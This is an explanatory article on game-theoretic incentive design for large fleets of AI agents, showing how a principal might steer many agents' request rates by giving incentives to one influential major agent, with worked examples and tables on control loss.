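# Steering many AI agents by giving incentives to one influential agent

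## Leaders, followers and large populations of agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Companies have begun to run such agents in large groups, and whoever runs or regulates a group (the *principal*) may be unable to reward or penalise every member. One proposed approach from game theory is for the principal to give incentives to one influential agent, the *major agent*, and rely on the many others, the *minor agents*, to adjust to what it does. The theory is older than language models, and its developers mostly had governments, firms and taxpayers in mind.

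Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has already run hundreds of agents at once on a single software project, according to Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. Fortune (2026) reported that long jobs with hundreds of agents remain expensive, even after a steep fall in prices.

Agents that share a service can also interfere with one another. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started eleven coding agents at the same time on one account with a model provider. Three crashed partway through, each after using about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill usage). The provider had enough capacity to serve all eleven in turn, and the authors estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the three crashes.

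In a larger hypothetical fleet of the same kind, 300 agents share a service that accepts 3,000 requests a minute. Each agent sends 14, for a total of 4,200 a minute, so many requests fail. One agent merges finished code into the project that all the others build on. The others tend to match its pace, because an agent that runs far ahead of the merges piles up work that may no longer fit, and one that lags behind has to redo things. If a principal got the merging agent down to 10 requests a minute, the whole fleet might fall to about 3,000, without the principal paying or penalising the other 299.

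### Moving first, and moving by a rule

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, and a cost for each player that depends on everyone's actions. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing an action from what it observes. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can lower its own cost by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. If all 300 agents send 14 requests a minute, and any agent that switched alone to 13 or 15 would do worse, then 14 each is a Nash equilibrium, even though the result is a jam. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, let alone for the principal.

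In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the followers then respond. For example, a large producer announces how much it will make, and a smaller rival then picks its own output. The leader works out how the followers would respond to each strategy and chooses the one that gives it the best outcome. With several followers, the response is a Nash equilibrium among them, and there may be more than one. Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, distinguishes an optimistic leader, who counts on the most favourable of these equilibria, from a pessimistic one, who plans for the worst. His own definition assumes an optimistic leader. A theorem that uses this definition may not guarantee that a principal gets good behaviour, because the followers may settle on a different equilibrium.

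The producer in the example commits to a fixed action, an output that stays the same whatever the rival does. An *incentive strategy* is a rule, announced in advance, that makes the principal's action depend on what the follower does, such as "8 credits for every request per minute above 10". *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes the principal in such a game as committing to a policy, a map from actions to payments. The literature calls these games reverse (or inverse) Stackelberg games.

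For example, suppose that sending $x$ requests a minute costs an agent $(x-14)^2$, so its best rate is 14, but the principal wants 10. A flat grant of 50 credits doesn't change the agent's choice, because the agent receives it at any rate. At a rate of 10, the slope of the agent's cost is $2(10-14)=-8$, so the agent could lower its cost by sending more requests. A charge of $8(x-10)$ cancels that slope. The agent's total cost, $(x-14)^2+8(x-10)$, is then lowest at $x=10$, where the charge is zero.

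Vasileiou and colleagues prove a general version for many agents, provided their costs curve upwards strongly enough to guarantee a single equilibrium. A linear charge whose slope offsets each agent's marginal gain at the target makes the target an equilibrium. It also never charges an agent more than any other convex rule that depends only on that agent's own action, makes the target an equilibrium and charges the same amount there, because a convex curve never falls below its tangent. The principal must know the slopes to set the charge, which is a demanding requirement.

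The principal could also get a rate of 10 by threatening to fine the agent 1,000 credits for any other rate. In theory the agent would comply. But if it aims at 10 and reaches 10.5 because a failed request was resent, it would pay 1,000 credits under the threat and only 4 under the graded charge. Theorists of incentive design tend to look for penalties that grow smoothly with the size of the deviation, because few policy-makers would be willing to enforce a huge fine for a small deviation. The case for graded penalties is, if anything, stronger for software, where small timing errors are routine.

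The *mean-field limit* is the model obtained as the number of players grows without bound, so that each player reacts to the population average but has no effect on it. A standard example, which *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) repeats, is a meeting that starts at a time that depends on when people arrive. Each person decides when to arrive based on the expected start time, and in an infinite crowd one late arrival doesn't change when the meeting starts. In a finite fleet, an agent that adds 10 requests a minute raises the average by 1 if there are ten agents and by 0.01 if there are a thousand.

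The limit is attractive because the analyst can solve one player's problem instead of thousands. The analyst finds a representative player's best response to a given average, then checks that a population of such players would reproduce that average. According to Laurière, the standard version assumes that all players have the same form of costs and that each responds to the distribution of the others, regardless of which player is which. Under these assumptions, the solution is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by deviating.

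The size of the error depends on the game. *On Convergence Rates of General N-Player Stackelberg Games* (Bensoussan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies games with one leader and $N$ followers. In a favourable special case, it gives an error bound that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, so going from 100 followers to 10,000 divides the bound by ten. In the general case the bound shrinks more slowly, and even more so when a follower's state takes many numbers to describe. A few hundred AI agents may therefore be further from the infinite-population limit than one would expect from their number.

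### Three arrangements that look alike

The simplest arrangement puts one leader over many equal followers. A government announces a tax code, and citizens file their returns. Xiang and Shi (2025), in *Robust Incentive Stackelberg Mean Field Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Game with Model Uncertainty*, give the example of ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Didi, which steer their drivers with prices and subsidies. With so many followers, they observe, the leader stops tailoring its treatment to individuals and works through general rules. (A common incentive of this kind can fail as the population grows, because each follower has less and less effect on the average to which the leader reacts.)

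A *major player* among minor players differs from a leader in that all the players choose their strategies at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium among all of them. The major player has more influence than the minor players. *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (2026) notes that any decision it makes affects every player and, through them, the average. *Complex Markets and Mean Field Games* (2026) uses this arrangement to model a dominant player in a market with many traders, and contrasts it with a classical Stackelberg game in that no player commits before the others.

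A major player can influence the others even when everyone chooses at the same moment, because they choose strategies, and a strategy can react to what a player sees. In *Major-Minor LQ Mean Field Games with Erroneous Initial Information* (2026), for instance, each minor agent observes its own state and the state of the major agent. All the players choose their rules at once and then follow them. As Laurière points out, a change in the major player's behavior can move the population average even if the minor players' rules stay the same. Random shocks to the major player also affect everyone, whereas shocks to the minor players cancel out in a large enough population. The average therefore remains random however large the population becomes, as Huang (2020) notes in *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with a Major Player*.

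Bensoussan and colleagues consider simultaneous play a limitation for economics, because most governing bodies have some authority to override and steer a community. They prefer models in which a leader commits first. Their objection is fair if the influential player is a government, but much weaker if it is one agent in a fleet, with no authority over its neighbours.

The *three-level structure* uses both ideas. At the top, a principal announces an incentive strategy for the major player alone. The major player and the minor players then choose their actions simultaneously and reach a Nash equilibrium. The principal's payments enter the major player's cost but not the minor players' costs, so they can affect the minor players only through what the major player does. The principal has only one agent to pay, but it generally does worse than it would if it could set every agent's action. This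 shortfall is its *control loss*.

Heinrich von Stackelberg described the leader-follower model in 1934, in a study of markets. Control theorists, including Yu-Chi Ho and his colleagues, developed incentive strategies from around the early 1980s. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, and independently Minyi Huang, Peter Caines and Roland Malhamé, founded the theory of mean-field games in the mid-2000s. Huang added a major player to these games in about 2010. Games with major and minor players already existed, but by Huang's account they were usually static and cooperative.

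The three-level model in which only one player receives incentives dates from 2022. Xiang and Shi cite earlier incentive games with three levels, but the 2022 model was new in combining an incentive at the top with simultaneous play below, between one major player and a population that can grow without bound. Laurière therefore classes it as a cross between the leader-follower and major-minor families.

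### The roles in a fleet of AI agents

In the invented fleet, the principal might be the company that owns the agents, the provider of the shared service, or a regulator. The natural action to study is the request rate, though the price an agent posts or the computing time it books would also work. No agent directly sees the service's spare capacity at a given moment, but each has its own partial view of it. Agyemang and colleagues describe how some providers attach to each reply a note of how many requests the account has left, and an agent also notices delays and error messages. In the theory, these are private observations.

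| Player | Action | What it observes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The charge or credit it applies to the major agent | Its own data on the service; the major agent's request rate | Failed and late work across the fleet, plus the expense of the incentive |
| Major agent | Its request rate | Its task queue; the delays and errors it meets | Its own wasted tokens and lost time, plus the principal's charge |
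| Minor agent | Its request rate | Its task queue, delays and errors; signs of the major agent's pace | Its own wasted tokens and lost time, including work out of step with the major agent |

The cost column is the weakest. A taxpayer bears a tax directly, but in the eleven-agent incident the people who ran the agents bore the waste of roughly 135,000 tokens and 15 minutes. The theory assumes that a language model acts as though wasted tokens were a cost to it, but whether it does depends on its training and instructions.

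The table also does not specify how strongly the minor agents respond. The *influence weight*, $w$, measures how far the average minor agent moves when the major agent moves by one unit. With $w=0.5$, a major agent that slows by 4 requests a minute slows the average minor agent by 2. The weight can also be negative. If the agents shared only a crowded service, a heavy user that slowed down would free capacity, and the others would have reason to speed up. The fleet above slows down with its major agent only because the agents also build on the same code.

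A principal that controls the agents' connection to a provider can ration it directly and does not need incentives. *HiveMind* describes software that sits between the agents and the provider, holds back requests when the service is busy and resends those that fail. In simulations with ten or more agents, Agyemang and colleagues found that it cut the share of agents that crashed from 72–100 per cent to 0–18 per cent. Incentives become relevant when the principal does not control the connection, for instance because the agents belong to different owners or reach the service by different routes.

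A major agent is different from an orchestrator, which hands out work to other agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) describes how Cursor's fleet used orchestrators. Planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Because the workers do the tasks that planners describe, giving a planner an incentive to issue different orders is ordinary delegation, and we can predict that the orders will reach the workers without solving for an equilibrium.

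An orchestrator gives the other agents orders, whereas the major agent influences them only through its own actions, which change what is best for each of them to do. If the other agents could ignore every message, an orchestrator would immediately lose its influence. The merging agent would keep its influence, because code that no longer fits the project would still leave its author worse off. A single agent can fill both roles, as a planner does when it also draws heavily on the service that its workers use. An incentive that slows such a planner affects both the tasks its workers receive and the capacity left for them, but the three-level model describes only the effect on capacity.

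## Why one common incentive fails as the fleet grows

Paying one agent out of 300 can make sense when the principal's only way to influence the whole fleet is a common incentive, such as a surcharge that every user of the shared service pays. The larger the fleet, the less one agent can affect the surcharge, and so the less reason it has to change its behavior. The theorists who proposed the three-level model in 2022 turned to it after proving that a common incentive can fail completely in a very large population.

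### One leader and N equal followers

The analysis starts with a game between one leader and $N$ followers. The leader announces a rule. Each follower sees a private signal about conditions that affect everyone, and the followers then choose their actions at the same time. Finally, the leader applies the rule to choose a single action, $u_0$. The followers' costs all have the same form, and each follower's cost depends on its own action, the followers' average action and $u_0$.

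To give an incentive, the leader needs to see either each follower's action or a summary, such as the average.

In the invented fleet, suppose the principal charges every agent the same levy, based on the average request rate $\bar x$. (A negative levy is a rebate.) As before, sending $x$ requests a minute costs an agent $(x-14)^2$, and the principal wants a rate of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the agents' other effects on one another. With a levy of $Q(\bar x-10)$, agent $i$ has a total cost of

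$$(x_i-14)^2+Q(\bar x-10).$$

For any finite number of agents, some slope $Q$ makes 10 requests each a Nash equilibrium. The 2022 work proves a general version of this. It starts from the actions the leader would pick if it could set everyone's, marked with stars, and adds a correction for each follower's deviation:

$$u_0=u_0^*+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i\,(u_i-u_i^*).$$

If every follower complies, the correction is zero and the leader takes the action it wanted. The slopes $Q_i$, which may depend on the signals, are set so that a small deviation changes $u_0$ by just enough to cancel what the follower would gain. Large deviations don't help the follower either, because its cost is convex (it curves upwards) and the rule is linear.

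The theorem requires costs to be smooth, bounded and convex, and actions to stay within a limited range. The followers must be interchangeable, and their signals must be independent given the common conditions. The leader's action must also matter to each follower at the target, since a levy can't influence an agent that is indifferent to credits.

Under these conditions, the leader loses nothing by treating the followers alike. Averaging a plan that treats them differently over all reorderings of the followers gives a plan that treats them alike and, by convexity, is at least as good for the leader.

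The theorem doesn't rule out other, worse equilibria. A strictly convex cost guarantees a unique response when there is one follower, but not when there are many. The levy example avoids this problem because each agent's best rate doesn't depend on what the others send.

### The slope has to grow with the fleet

Suppose one agent sends $10+d$ requests a minute and the others each send 10. The average rises by $d/N$, so the levy rises by $Qd/N$. For a small $d$, the agent saves about $8d$ credits in its own costs. The increase in the levy cancels this saving only if $Q/N=8$, so the principal needs a slope of $Q=8N$.

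The first step, that one follower barely moves the average, is usually convenient in this field, as it is in *Nonlinear Open-Loop Mean field Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Game* (2025). In the Stackelberg games that Bensoussan and colleagues study, the followers' choices and their average are functions of the leader's path, and no follower needs to influence the leader. But an incentive works only if the follower expects its own action to change what the leader does.

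A steep slope would be harmless if every agent hit its target exactly, because the levy would then be zero. But if each agent's rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 request a minute, the error in the average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt N$. Multiplying by $8N$ gives a levy with a standard deviation of $8\sqrt N$.

| Agents | Slope needed | Standard deviation of each agent's levy | Each agent's levy if the whole fleet runs 0.5 too high |
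|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 80 | 25 | 40 |
| 300 | 2,400 | 139 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 800 | 40,000 |

With 300 agents, an agent that could save at most 16 credits by ignoring the target faces swings of 139 credits, caused almost entirely by other agents. The last column shows a worse but plausible case, since a brief fault in the service could make every agent resend a few requests. The principal can also misestimate the average, and an error of 0.1 makes it overcharge or undercharge each of the 300 agents by 240 credits.

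Seeing each agent's rate separately doesn't help the principal if the levy is still common to all. The principal could announce that every request above 10, by any agent, adds 8 credits to everyone's levy. But 8 times the sum of 300 deviations equals 2,400 times their average, so this rule is equivalent to the old one.

### The result for very large populations

The formal result is for a quadratic Gaussian game, where costs are sums of squares and the random quantities are normally distributed. A common shock $\omega$ hits the system. Follower $i$ takes action $u_i$, and the leader takes action $u_0$. The follower's cost is $r u_i^2$ for its own effort plus $q(u_i+u_0+\omega+\bar u)^2$ for the remaining imbalance, where $\bar u$ is the followers' average action. The leader's cost has one term for its own effort and one for the imbalance $u_0+\omega+\bar u$. Each player receives a noisy signal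 of the shock, and the leader also sees all the followers' signals and their average action.

The leader would prefer the followers to cancel the shock on their own. If there are many followers and each sets its action to minus its signal, the noise averages out and their actions cancel the shock, so the leader doesn't need to act. But because the others have already cancelled the shock, each follower could then reduce both parts of its cost by moving its action $u_i$ towards zero.

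Let $s$ be the slope of the leader's rule with respect to the average. At the target, a follower in a large population expects an imbalance term of about $u_i$. If it changes its action by one unit, that term changes by $1+(1+s)/N$. The follower has no reason to deviate if

$$r u_i+q u_i\left(1+\frac{1+s}{N}\right)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=-N\left(1+\frac{r}{q}\right)-1.$$

With $r=q$ and 300 followers, the leader would have to move by about 600 units for every unit by which the average strays.

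This calculation assumes a linear rule, but the 2022 result covers every rule that is differentiable in the average. No sequence of such rules, one for each population size $N$, can both converge as $N$ grows and keep the mean square of the slope at the target bounded. A more elaborate curve doesn't help, because only the slope at the target matters to a follower considering a small deviation. The game with a common incentive therefore has no well-behaved mean-field limit of this kind, even though it has a solution for each finite $N$.

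This result covers only one game, so it proves that the limit can fail to exist, but not that it must. The same problem arises in the levy example, though, where the costs are quite different. The argument requires only that the temptation stay about the same size while each follower's influence on the average shrinks like $1/N$. The slope could stay bounded if the temptation also shrank, for instance because the followers would choose something very close to the target anyway.

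The proof relies on derivatives, so it doesn't cover threats, such as a fine that applies in full as soon as the average passes 10. The theorists expect the same conclusion for threats but do not prove it. In the levy example, the answer depends on noise. If agents hit their rates exactly and the principal measures them exactly, one agent that sends 11 requests raises the average of 300 agents to 10.003 and triggers the fine for everyone. Any fine above 16 credits would deter it, however large the fleet. (There would also be a bad equilibrium. If all the agents send 14, none of them can bring the average back to 10 alone, so they all pay the fine and carry on.)

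With the random errors described above, the average exceeds 10 about half the time even if every agent aims at 10. An extra request from one agent raises the probability of a fine by only about $1/\sqrt{2\pi N}$. To offset the 8 credits an agent gains from each extra request, the fine must be about $8\sqrt{2\pi N}$, which is roughly 350 credits for 300 agents and 3,500 for 30,000. Each agent would pay this fine about half the time even if all of them complied. So in this example, at least, threatening a fine doesn't make the common incentive work.

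### Charging each agent separately

All of this assumes that the leader takes one action that affects every follower. If the principal can charge each agent $8(x_i-10)$ for its own requests, the slope stays at 8 whatever the size of the fleet. Vasileiou and colleagues study this kind of charge. The rule can be the same for everyone, as with an income tax, because each agent still gets a separate bill. A central bank's interest rate, by contrast, is a single number that no ordinary borrower can change.

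The total cost of separate charges grows with the fleet, because the principal has to measure and bill every agent. If the agents' owners are free to leave, the principal may also have to compensate them for the 16 credits that each agent loses by running at 10 instead of 14. That compensation comes to 4,800 credits for 300 agents and 160,000 for 10,000. The cost per agent doesn't rise, so a principal that gains enough from each agent's compliance may be willing to pay it.

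As a middle course, the principal could divide the fleet into groups of ten and base each group's levy on that group's average. The slope would be 80 regardless of the number of groups, and the principal would need only a tenth as many meters. But each agent would still pay for errors by the other nine.

Xiang and Shi derive incentive strategies for large populations whose slope doesn't grow with $N$. This might seem to contradict the negative result, but their leader has a separate control for each follower. For a large population, the rule for follower $i$ is

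$$u_{0i}=\bar u_0^*+L\,(u_{1i}-\bar u_1^*).$$

Here $u_{1i}$ is the follower's action, $u_{0i}$ is the leader's control over that follower, and the starred terms are the averages the leader wants. The slope $L$ can vary over time but is the same for every follower. A follower that deviates by $d$ changes its own $u_{0i}$ by $Ld$, with no division by $N$. Xiang and Shi mention benchmark interest rates, taxes and subsidies as incentives for large populations. Taxes and subsidies fit the model well, but a benchmark interest rate doesn't, because it can't respond to each borrower separately.

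The paper's model also gives the leader an unusually lenient cost function. It includes the square of the average control, rather than the sum of squares one might expect. Steering 10,000 followers therefore need not cost the leader more than steering 100, and controls that push different followers in opposite directions can offset each other. A principal that pays every agent in credits would have neither advantage.

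Xiang and Shi also count the incentive as successful if the followers' average matches the target in the limit, even if individual followers don't. With a target of 10 requests a minute, half the fleet could send 5 and the other half 15. That might suit a principal that cares only about the load on a shared service, but not one that needs the agents to keep pace with each other's code.

Given these assumptions, the leader's shortfall from its optimum and the most a follower could gain by deviating from the strategies are both at most of order $1/\sqrt N$, so both are small in large populations. The strategies are robust in that they allow for an unknown disturbance to the leader's state, which Xiang and Shi model as an opponent trying to raise the leader's costs.

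It is less certain that a suitable $L$ exists, because $L$ has to solve a system of coupled equations. Xiang and Shi prove that a solution exists in a special case, and compute one numerically for an example with 100 followers. In that example, the followers' average behaviour in the large-population limit matches the target throughout.

In the special case, the leader wants the followers to exert no control. It sets $L$ so that its own control exactly cancels the effect of each follower's action on that follower's state. Acting then carries a penalty for the follower and doesn't change its state, so the follower does nothing. This method enforces inaction, but we can learn little from it about more demanding targets. A principal that can only apply one common incentive couldn't use it, because cancelling one agent's action would disturb all the others.

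Other positive results for large populations also limit how steep the incentives can be. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Yardim and colleagues, 2025) proves that the approximation error is of order $1/\sqrt N$ when rewards change at a limited rate. A levy with a slope of $8N$ would exceed that limit once $N$ is large enough.

A principal that can't afford to meter every agent, or can't charge them separately, could still meter a few. This would achieve little if each metered agent had only a $1/N$ share of influence over the rest. The three-level model therefore gives the incentive to an agent whose influence doesn't shrink as the fleet grows.

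## The model with one paid agent

The three-level game lasts a single round. A common shock, such as a drop in the capacity of a shared service, affects every player, and each player gets a noisy signal of it. Play then goes as follows:

1. The principal announces a rule that makes its own action depend on what the major agent does.
2. The major agent and all the minor agents choose their actions at the same time.
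3. The principal observes the major agent's action and applies the rule.

| Player | What it sees before acting | What its cost depends on, besides the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Its own signal; the major agent's signal and action | Its own action, the major agent's action and the minor agents' average action |
| Major agent | Its own signal | The same three actions |
| Minor agent | Its own signal; the major agent's signal | Its own action, the major agent's action and the minor agents' average action |

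The principal doesn't see what the minor agents do, not even on average.

The principal must see the major agent's signal as well as its action, because the right action depends on the signal. If the merging agent in the invented fleet slows to 8 requests a minute, the principal can't tell from that alone whether the agent is ignoring its target or slowing down, as the principal would want, because its error messages have doubled.

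The minor agents see the major agent's signal but not its action, so they must predict what it will do. In this model, an incentive can't affect their behaviour if they don't know about it. Real agents could learn its effects over many rounds, but the model has only one round. *Master equation of discrete-time Stackelberg mean field games with multiple leaders* (2022) covers many periods and allows several leaders and several major followers. But each leader in that paper acts on its own private information and the state of the minor population, so no leader rewards or penalises a major follower for a particular action.

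### The rule and when it works

The principal's rule is

$$u_0=u_0^*+Q\,(u_M-u_M^*).$$

This incentive has the same form as the common incentive, except that it depends on only the major agent's deviation. Here $u_M$ is the major agent's action, $u_M^*$ is its target, $u_0^*$ is what the principal does if the major agent complies, and $Q$ is the slope. The charge of $8(x-10)$ credits is an example. The targets and the slope can depend on the signals, so the major agent's target might be 10 requests a minute on a normal day and 6 when the service is performing poorly.

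The principal finds the targets by first solving an easier problem, in which it can give the major agent orders. For each action the major agent could take, the principal works out how the minor agents would respond in equilibrium. It then picks the pair of actions, its own and the major agent's, that gives it the lowest expected cost after that response. According to the main theorem of the 2022 work, the principal can get the same result without giving orders by announcing a rule of the form above.

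The theorem's two main conditions are that the major agent's cost is smooth and strictly convex, and that the principal's action affects that cost at the target. The technical conditions are that the principal and the major agent choose from limited ranges, the other players' costs are continuous, and the players' signals are independent given the shock.

The proof builds on a single-follower result from *Affine Incentive Schemes for Stochastic Systems with Dynamic Information* (Basar, 1984). Suppose we plot the major agent's action on the horizontal axis and the principal's on the vertical axis, mark the target pair, and shade every pair that would cost the major agent no more than the target does. The target lies on the edge of the shaded region, and because the cost is strictly convex, that edge has no straight stretches. We can therefore draw a straight line that touches the region only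 at the target. The principal announces this line as its rule. The major agent can then pick any point on the line, but every point except the target costs it more.

The argument fails if the line is vertical, because a vertical line doesn't determine the principal's action. The line is vertical when the principal's action doesn't affect the major agent's cost at the target, which is why the theorem needs its second condition.

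Adding the minor agents changes little. All agents in the fleet move at once, so when considering a deviation, the major agent takes the minor agents' actions as given and in effect plays against the principal alone. The minor agents' payoffs depend on the major agent's action but not on the principal's, so if the major agent will hit its target, they have no reason to depart from the planned response.

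When the actions are single numbers and the players share the same information, the slope is

$$Q=-\frac{\partial c_M/\partial u_M}{\partial c_M/\partial u_0},$$

where $c_M$ is the major agent's cost and we take both derivatives at the target. The numerator is what the agent would gain or lose from a small change in its own action if the principal didn't react. The denominator measures how much it cares about the principal's action. In the request-rate example these are $-8$ and 1, which gives the slope of 8. If credits mattered to the agent only a hundredth as much, the slope would have to be 800.

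Convexity matters because the slope cancels only the gain from small deviations. Suppose the agent could send all its requests through a different provider for a total of 50 credits. Its cost would then drop sharply at a rate of zero, so the cost would no longer be convex. Under the charge of $8(x-10)$, an agent that complies has a cost of 16 credits. An agent that leaves the service pays 50 and collects a rebate of 80, for a net gain of 30. The principal would have to cap the rebate or use another rule.

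If the principal knows something that the major agent doesn't, more than one slope can work, because the agent can respond only to what it expects the principal to do. Basar gives a numerical example with at least two suitable rules, including one whose slope varies with the principal's private signal and one whose slope is fixed.

### A worked example

The 2022 work illustrates the model with a game in which costs are sums of squares and the signals are noisy. Without the noise, the game is simple enough to solve by hand. Let the shock be 1, let everyone know it, and let there be infinitely many minor agents, whose average action is $\bar u$. With one choice of weights, the costs are

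$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{principal:}\quad & 2u_0^2+(u_0+u_M+\bar u+1)^2+(u_0+u_M)^2\\
\text{major agent:}\quad & u_M^2+(u_0+u_M+\bar u+1)^2\\
\text{minor agent } i:\quad & 2u_i^2+(u_i+u_M+\bar u+1)^2
\end{aligned}
$$

We can think of the shock as one unit of excess load, which the players reduce by taking negative actions. Each player is penalized for the remaining load and for its own effort. The principal's last term penalizes its combined work with the major agent, so it prefers that the minor agents do most of the work. A minor agent's bracket counts its own action separately from the average, so the agent has some reason to act even in an infinite fleet.

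We start with the minor agents. One of them can't move the average, so it minimises its cost by setting

$$2u_i+(u_i+u_M+\bar u+1)=0.$$

All the minor agents face the same condition, so they choose the same action, $u_i=\bar u$. Substituting this into the condition gives $\bar u=-(1+u_M)/4$. If the major agent does more of the work, the minor agents do less.

Next, we find the targets. Substituting this response into the principal's cost gives

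$$2u_0^2+\left(u_0+\tfrac34(1+u_M)\right)^2+(u_0+u_M)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $u_0$ and $u_M$ to zero, and halving them, gives

$$4u_0+\tfrac74u_M+\tfrac34=0,\qquad \tfrac74u_0+\tfrac{25}{16}u_M+\tfrac{9}{16}=0.$$

The solution is $u_0^*=-1/17$ and $u_M^*=-5/17$, to which the minor agents respond with $\bar u=-3/17$. The remaining load is $1-9/17=8/17$, and the principal's cost is

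$$\frac{2+64+36}{289}=\frac{6}{17}\approx0.353.$$

Finally, we choose the slope so that the major agent wants to hit its target. It takes the minor agents' actions as given, but it knows that the principal will move by $Q$ for each unit that it moves itself. Its condition at the target is

$$u_M^*+(1+Q)\cdot\tfrac{8}{17}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1+Q=\tfrac58\quad\text{and}\quad Q=-\tfrac38.$$

If the major agent does one more unit of work than its target, the principal undoes three-eighths of it. The extra work then removes only five-eighths of a unit of load, so it is no longer worthwhile.

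The principal discourages the major agent from working, which gets the minor agents to do more. Left alone, the major agent would choose $-3/7$, or about $-0.43$, and the minor agents would leave much of the job to it. The principal holds it to about $-0.29$. The principal doesn't pay anyone in this example, but influences the major agent by making its own work on the load depend on what that agent does.

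We can compare the rule with other ways the principal could behave. Small changes to the same first-order conditions give the following results.

| What the principal does | Principal | Major agent | Average minor agent | Remaining load | Principal's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays passive at $u_0=0$ | 0 | −0.429 | −0.143 | 0.429 | 0.367 |
| Commits to the best fixed action | −0.024 | −0.415 | −0.146 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
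| Decides after seeing the major agent's action | −0.081 | −0.243 | −0.189 | 0.486 | 0.355 |
| Announces the rule with slope −3/8 | −0.059 | −0.294 | −0.176 | 0.471 | 0.353 |
| Controls every agent | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The rule reduces the principal's cost from $18/49$ (0.367) to $6/17$ (0.353), only about 4 per cent. Most of this gain comes from reacting to the major agent. A principal that chose its best response after seeing the major agent's action would do nearly as well without announcing a rule, because in this game it would want to offset some of the extra work anyway. The announcement would matter far more if the principal disliked reacting. For instance, if collecting a charge took staff time, the principal would prefer not to collect it once the agent had acted, and the agent would know this.

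Compared with the passive case, the major agent's cost falls from 0.367 to 0.308, while each minor agent's rises from 0.122 to 0.187. The minor agents do more work because of an incentive that the principal offers only to the major agent.

### Control loss

The formula for the control loss, the price of steering only the major agent, is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{control loss}={}&\min_{u_0,\,u_M} c_0\big(u_0,u_M,\text{the minor agents' response to }u_M\big)\\
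&-\min_{u_0,\,u_M,\,u_1,\dots,u_N} c_0(u_0,u_M,\bar u).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $c_0$ is the principal's cost. With random shocks, we would compare expected costs and choose strategies instead of single actions. The loss can't be negative, because a principal that controlled every agent could tell the minor agents to do what they would have done anyway.

In the worked example, a principal with full control would order each minor agent to choose $-1$. The load would disappear, nobody else would have to act, and the principal's cost would be zero. The control loss is therefore the full 0.353. No other rule could reduce it, because this one already gets the major agent to do exactly what the principal wants, given how the minor agents respond.

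Full control isn't necessarily good for anyone else, though. Each minor agent's cost would be 3, about sixteen times its cost under the rule. The principal's cost function leaves out the minor agents' effort. If the principal owned the agents and paid for their computing time, it would presumably count that effort, and the control loss would be smaller.

The 2022 work also gives an example with no control loss at all. The minor agents there are pure imitators. Each of them has the cost

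$$(u_i-\bar u)^2+(u_i-u_M)^2,$$

so it wants to match both the other minor agents and the major agent. Everyone in the fleet sees the same signal, and the principal wants all the agents to take the same action. If the major agent takes that action, the minor agents copy it exactly.

In an example with a known shock of 1 and infinitely many minor agents, the principal's cost is $2u_0^2+(u_0+\bar u+1)^2$ and the major agent's cost is the same as before. If the principal stays passive, the whole fleet settles at $-1/3$ and the principal's cost is $4/9$, or 0.444. If it announces the rule $u_0=-2(u_M+1)$, the major agent chooses $-1$, the minor agents follow, and the principal's cost is zero, the same as it would be with full control.

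The major agent's cost rises from $2/9$ to 2, so it would leave if the model allowed it. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) describes principal–agent problems as Stackelberg games with the extra condition that each agent must get at least some minimum. A principal whose major agent belongs to someone else would probably have to meet such a condition, and might have to settle for a less ambitious target.

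Imitation alone doesn't remove the control loss, because even if the minor agents copy the major agent perfectly, it can't lead them to do something different from what it does itself. Suppose the minor agents are imitators but the principal has its original cost, which includes the term $(u_0+u_M)^2$. The principal would now like the minor agents to work while the major agent rests, but imitators won't work unless the major agent does. The principal's best option is to aim for $-5/11$ from the whole fleet, at a cost of $2/11$, or about 0.18. With full control, its cost would again be zero.

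An older model suggests that the loss depends on the tools available to the major agent. *Stochastic Incentive Problems with Partial Dynamic Information and Multiple Levels of Hierarchy* (Basar, 1989) studies a chain of three players. The leader announces a rule, the middle player then announces its own rule for the bottom player, and the bottom player acts. The paper's example is a government that sets the price in a market with a state enterprise and a private firm. Under certain conditions, the leader reaches its ideal outcome even if its action has no direct effect on the bottom player, because the leader gives the middle player a reason to want that outcome and the middle player has the means to enforce it.

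In the 2022 model, the major agent cannot give incentives to the minor agents. A principal could try to reduce its control loss by allowing this, but with many minor agents, the major agent could then face the same problem the principal started with.

### Fleets of different sizes

The worked example assumed infinitely many minor agents. With $N$ of them, each has a small effect on the average, and the equilibrium response becomes

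$$\bar u=-\frac{1+u_M}{2+2N/(N+1)}.$$

The rest of the calculation is the same. With full control, the principal's cost is still zero for any $N$, so the principal's cost under the rule equals the control loss.

| Minor agents | Slope $Q$ | Principal's cost under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5000 | 0.2963 |
| 10 | −0.3929 | 0.3450 |
| 300 | −0.3756 | 0.3527 |
| Infinitely many | −0.3750 | 0.3529 |

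Unlike the slope of a common incentive, this one settles down as the fleet grows.

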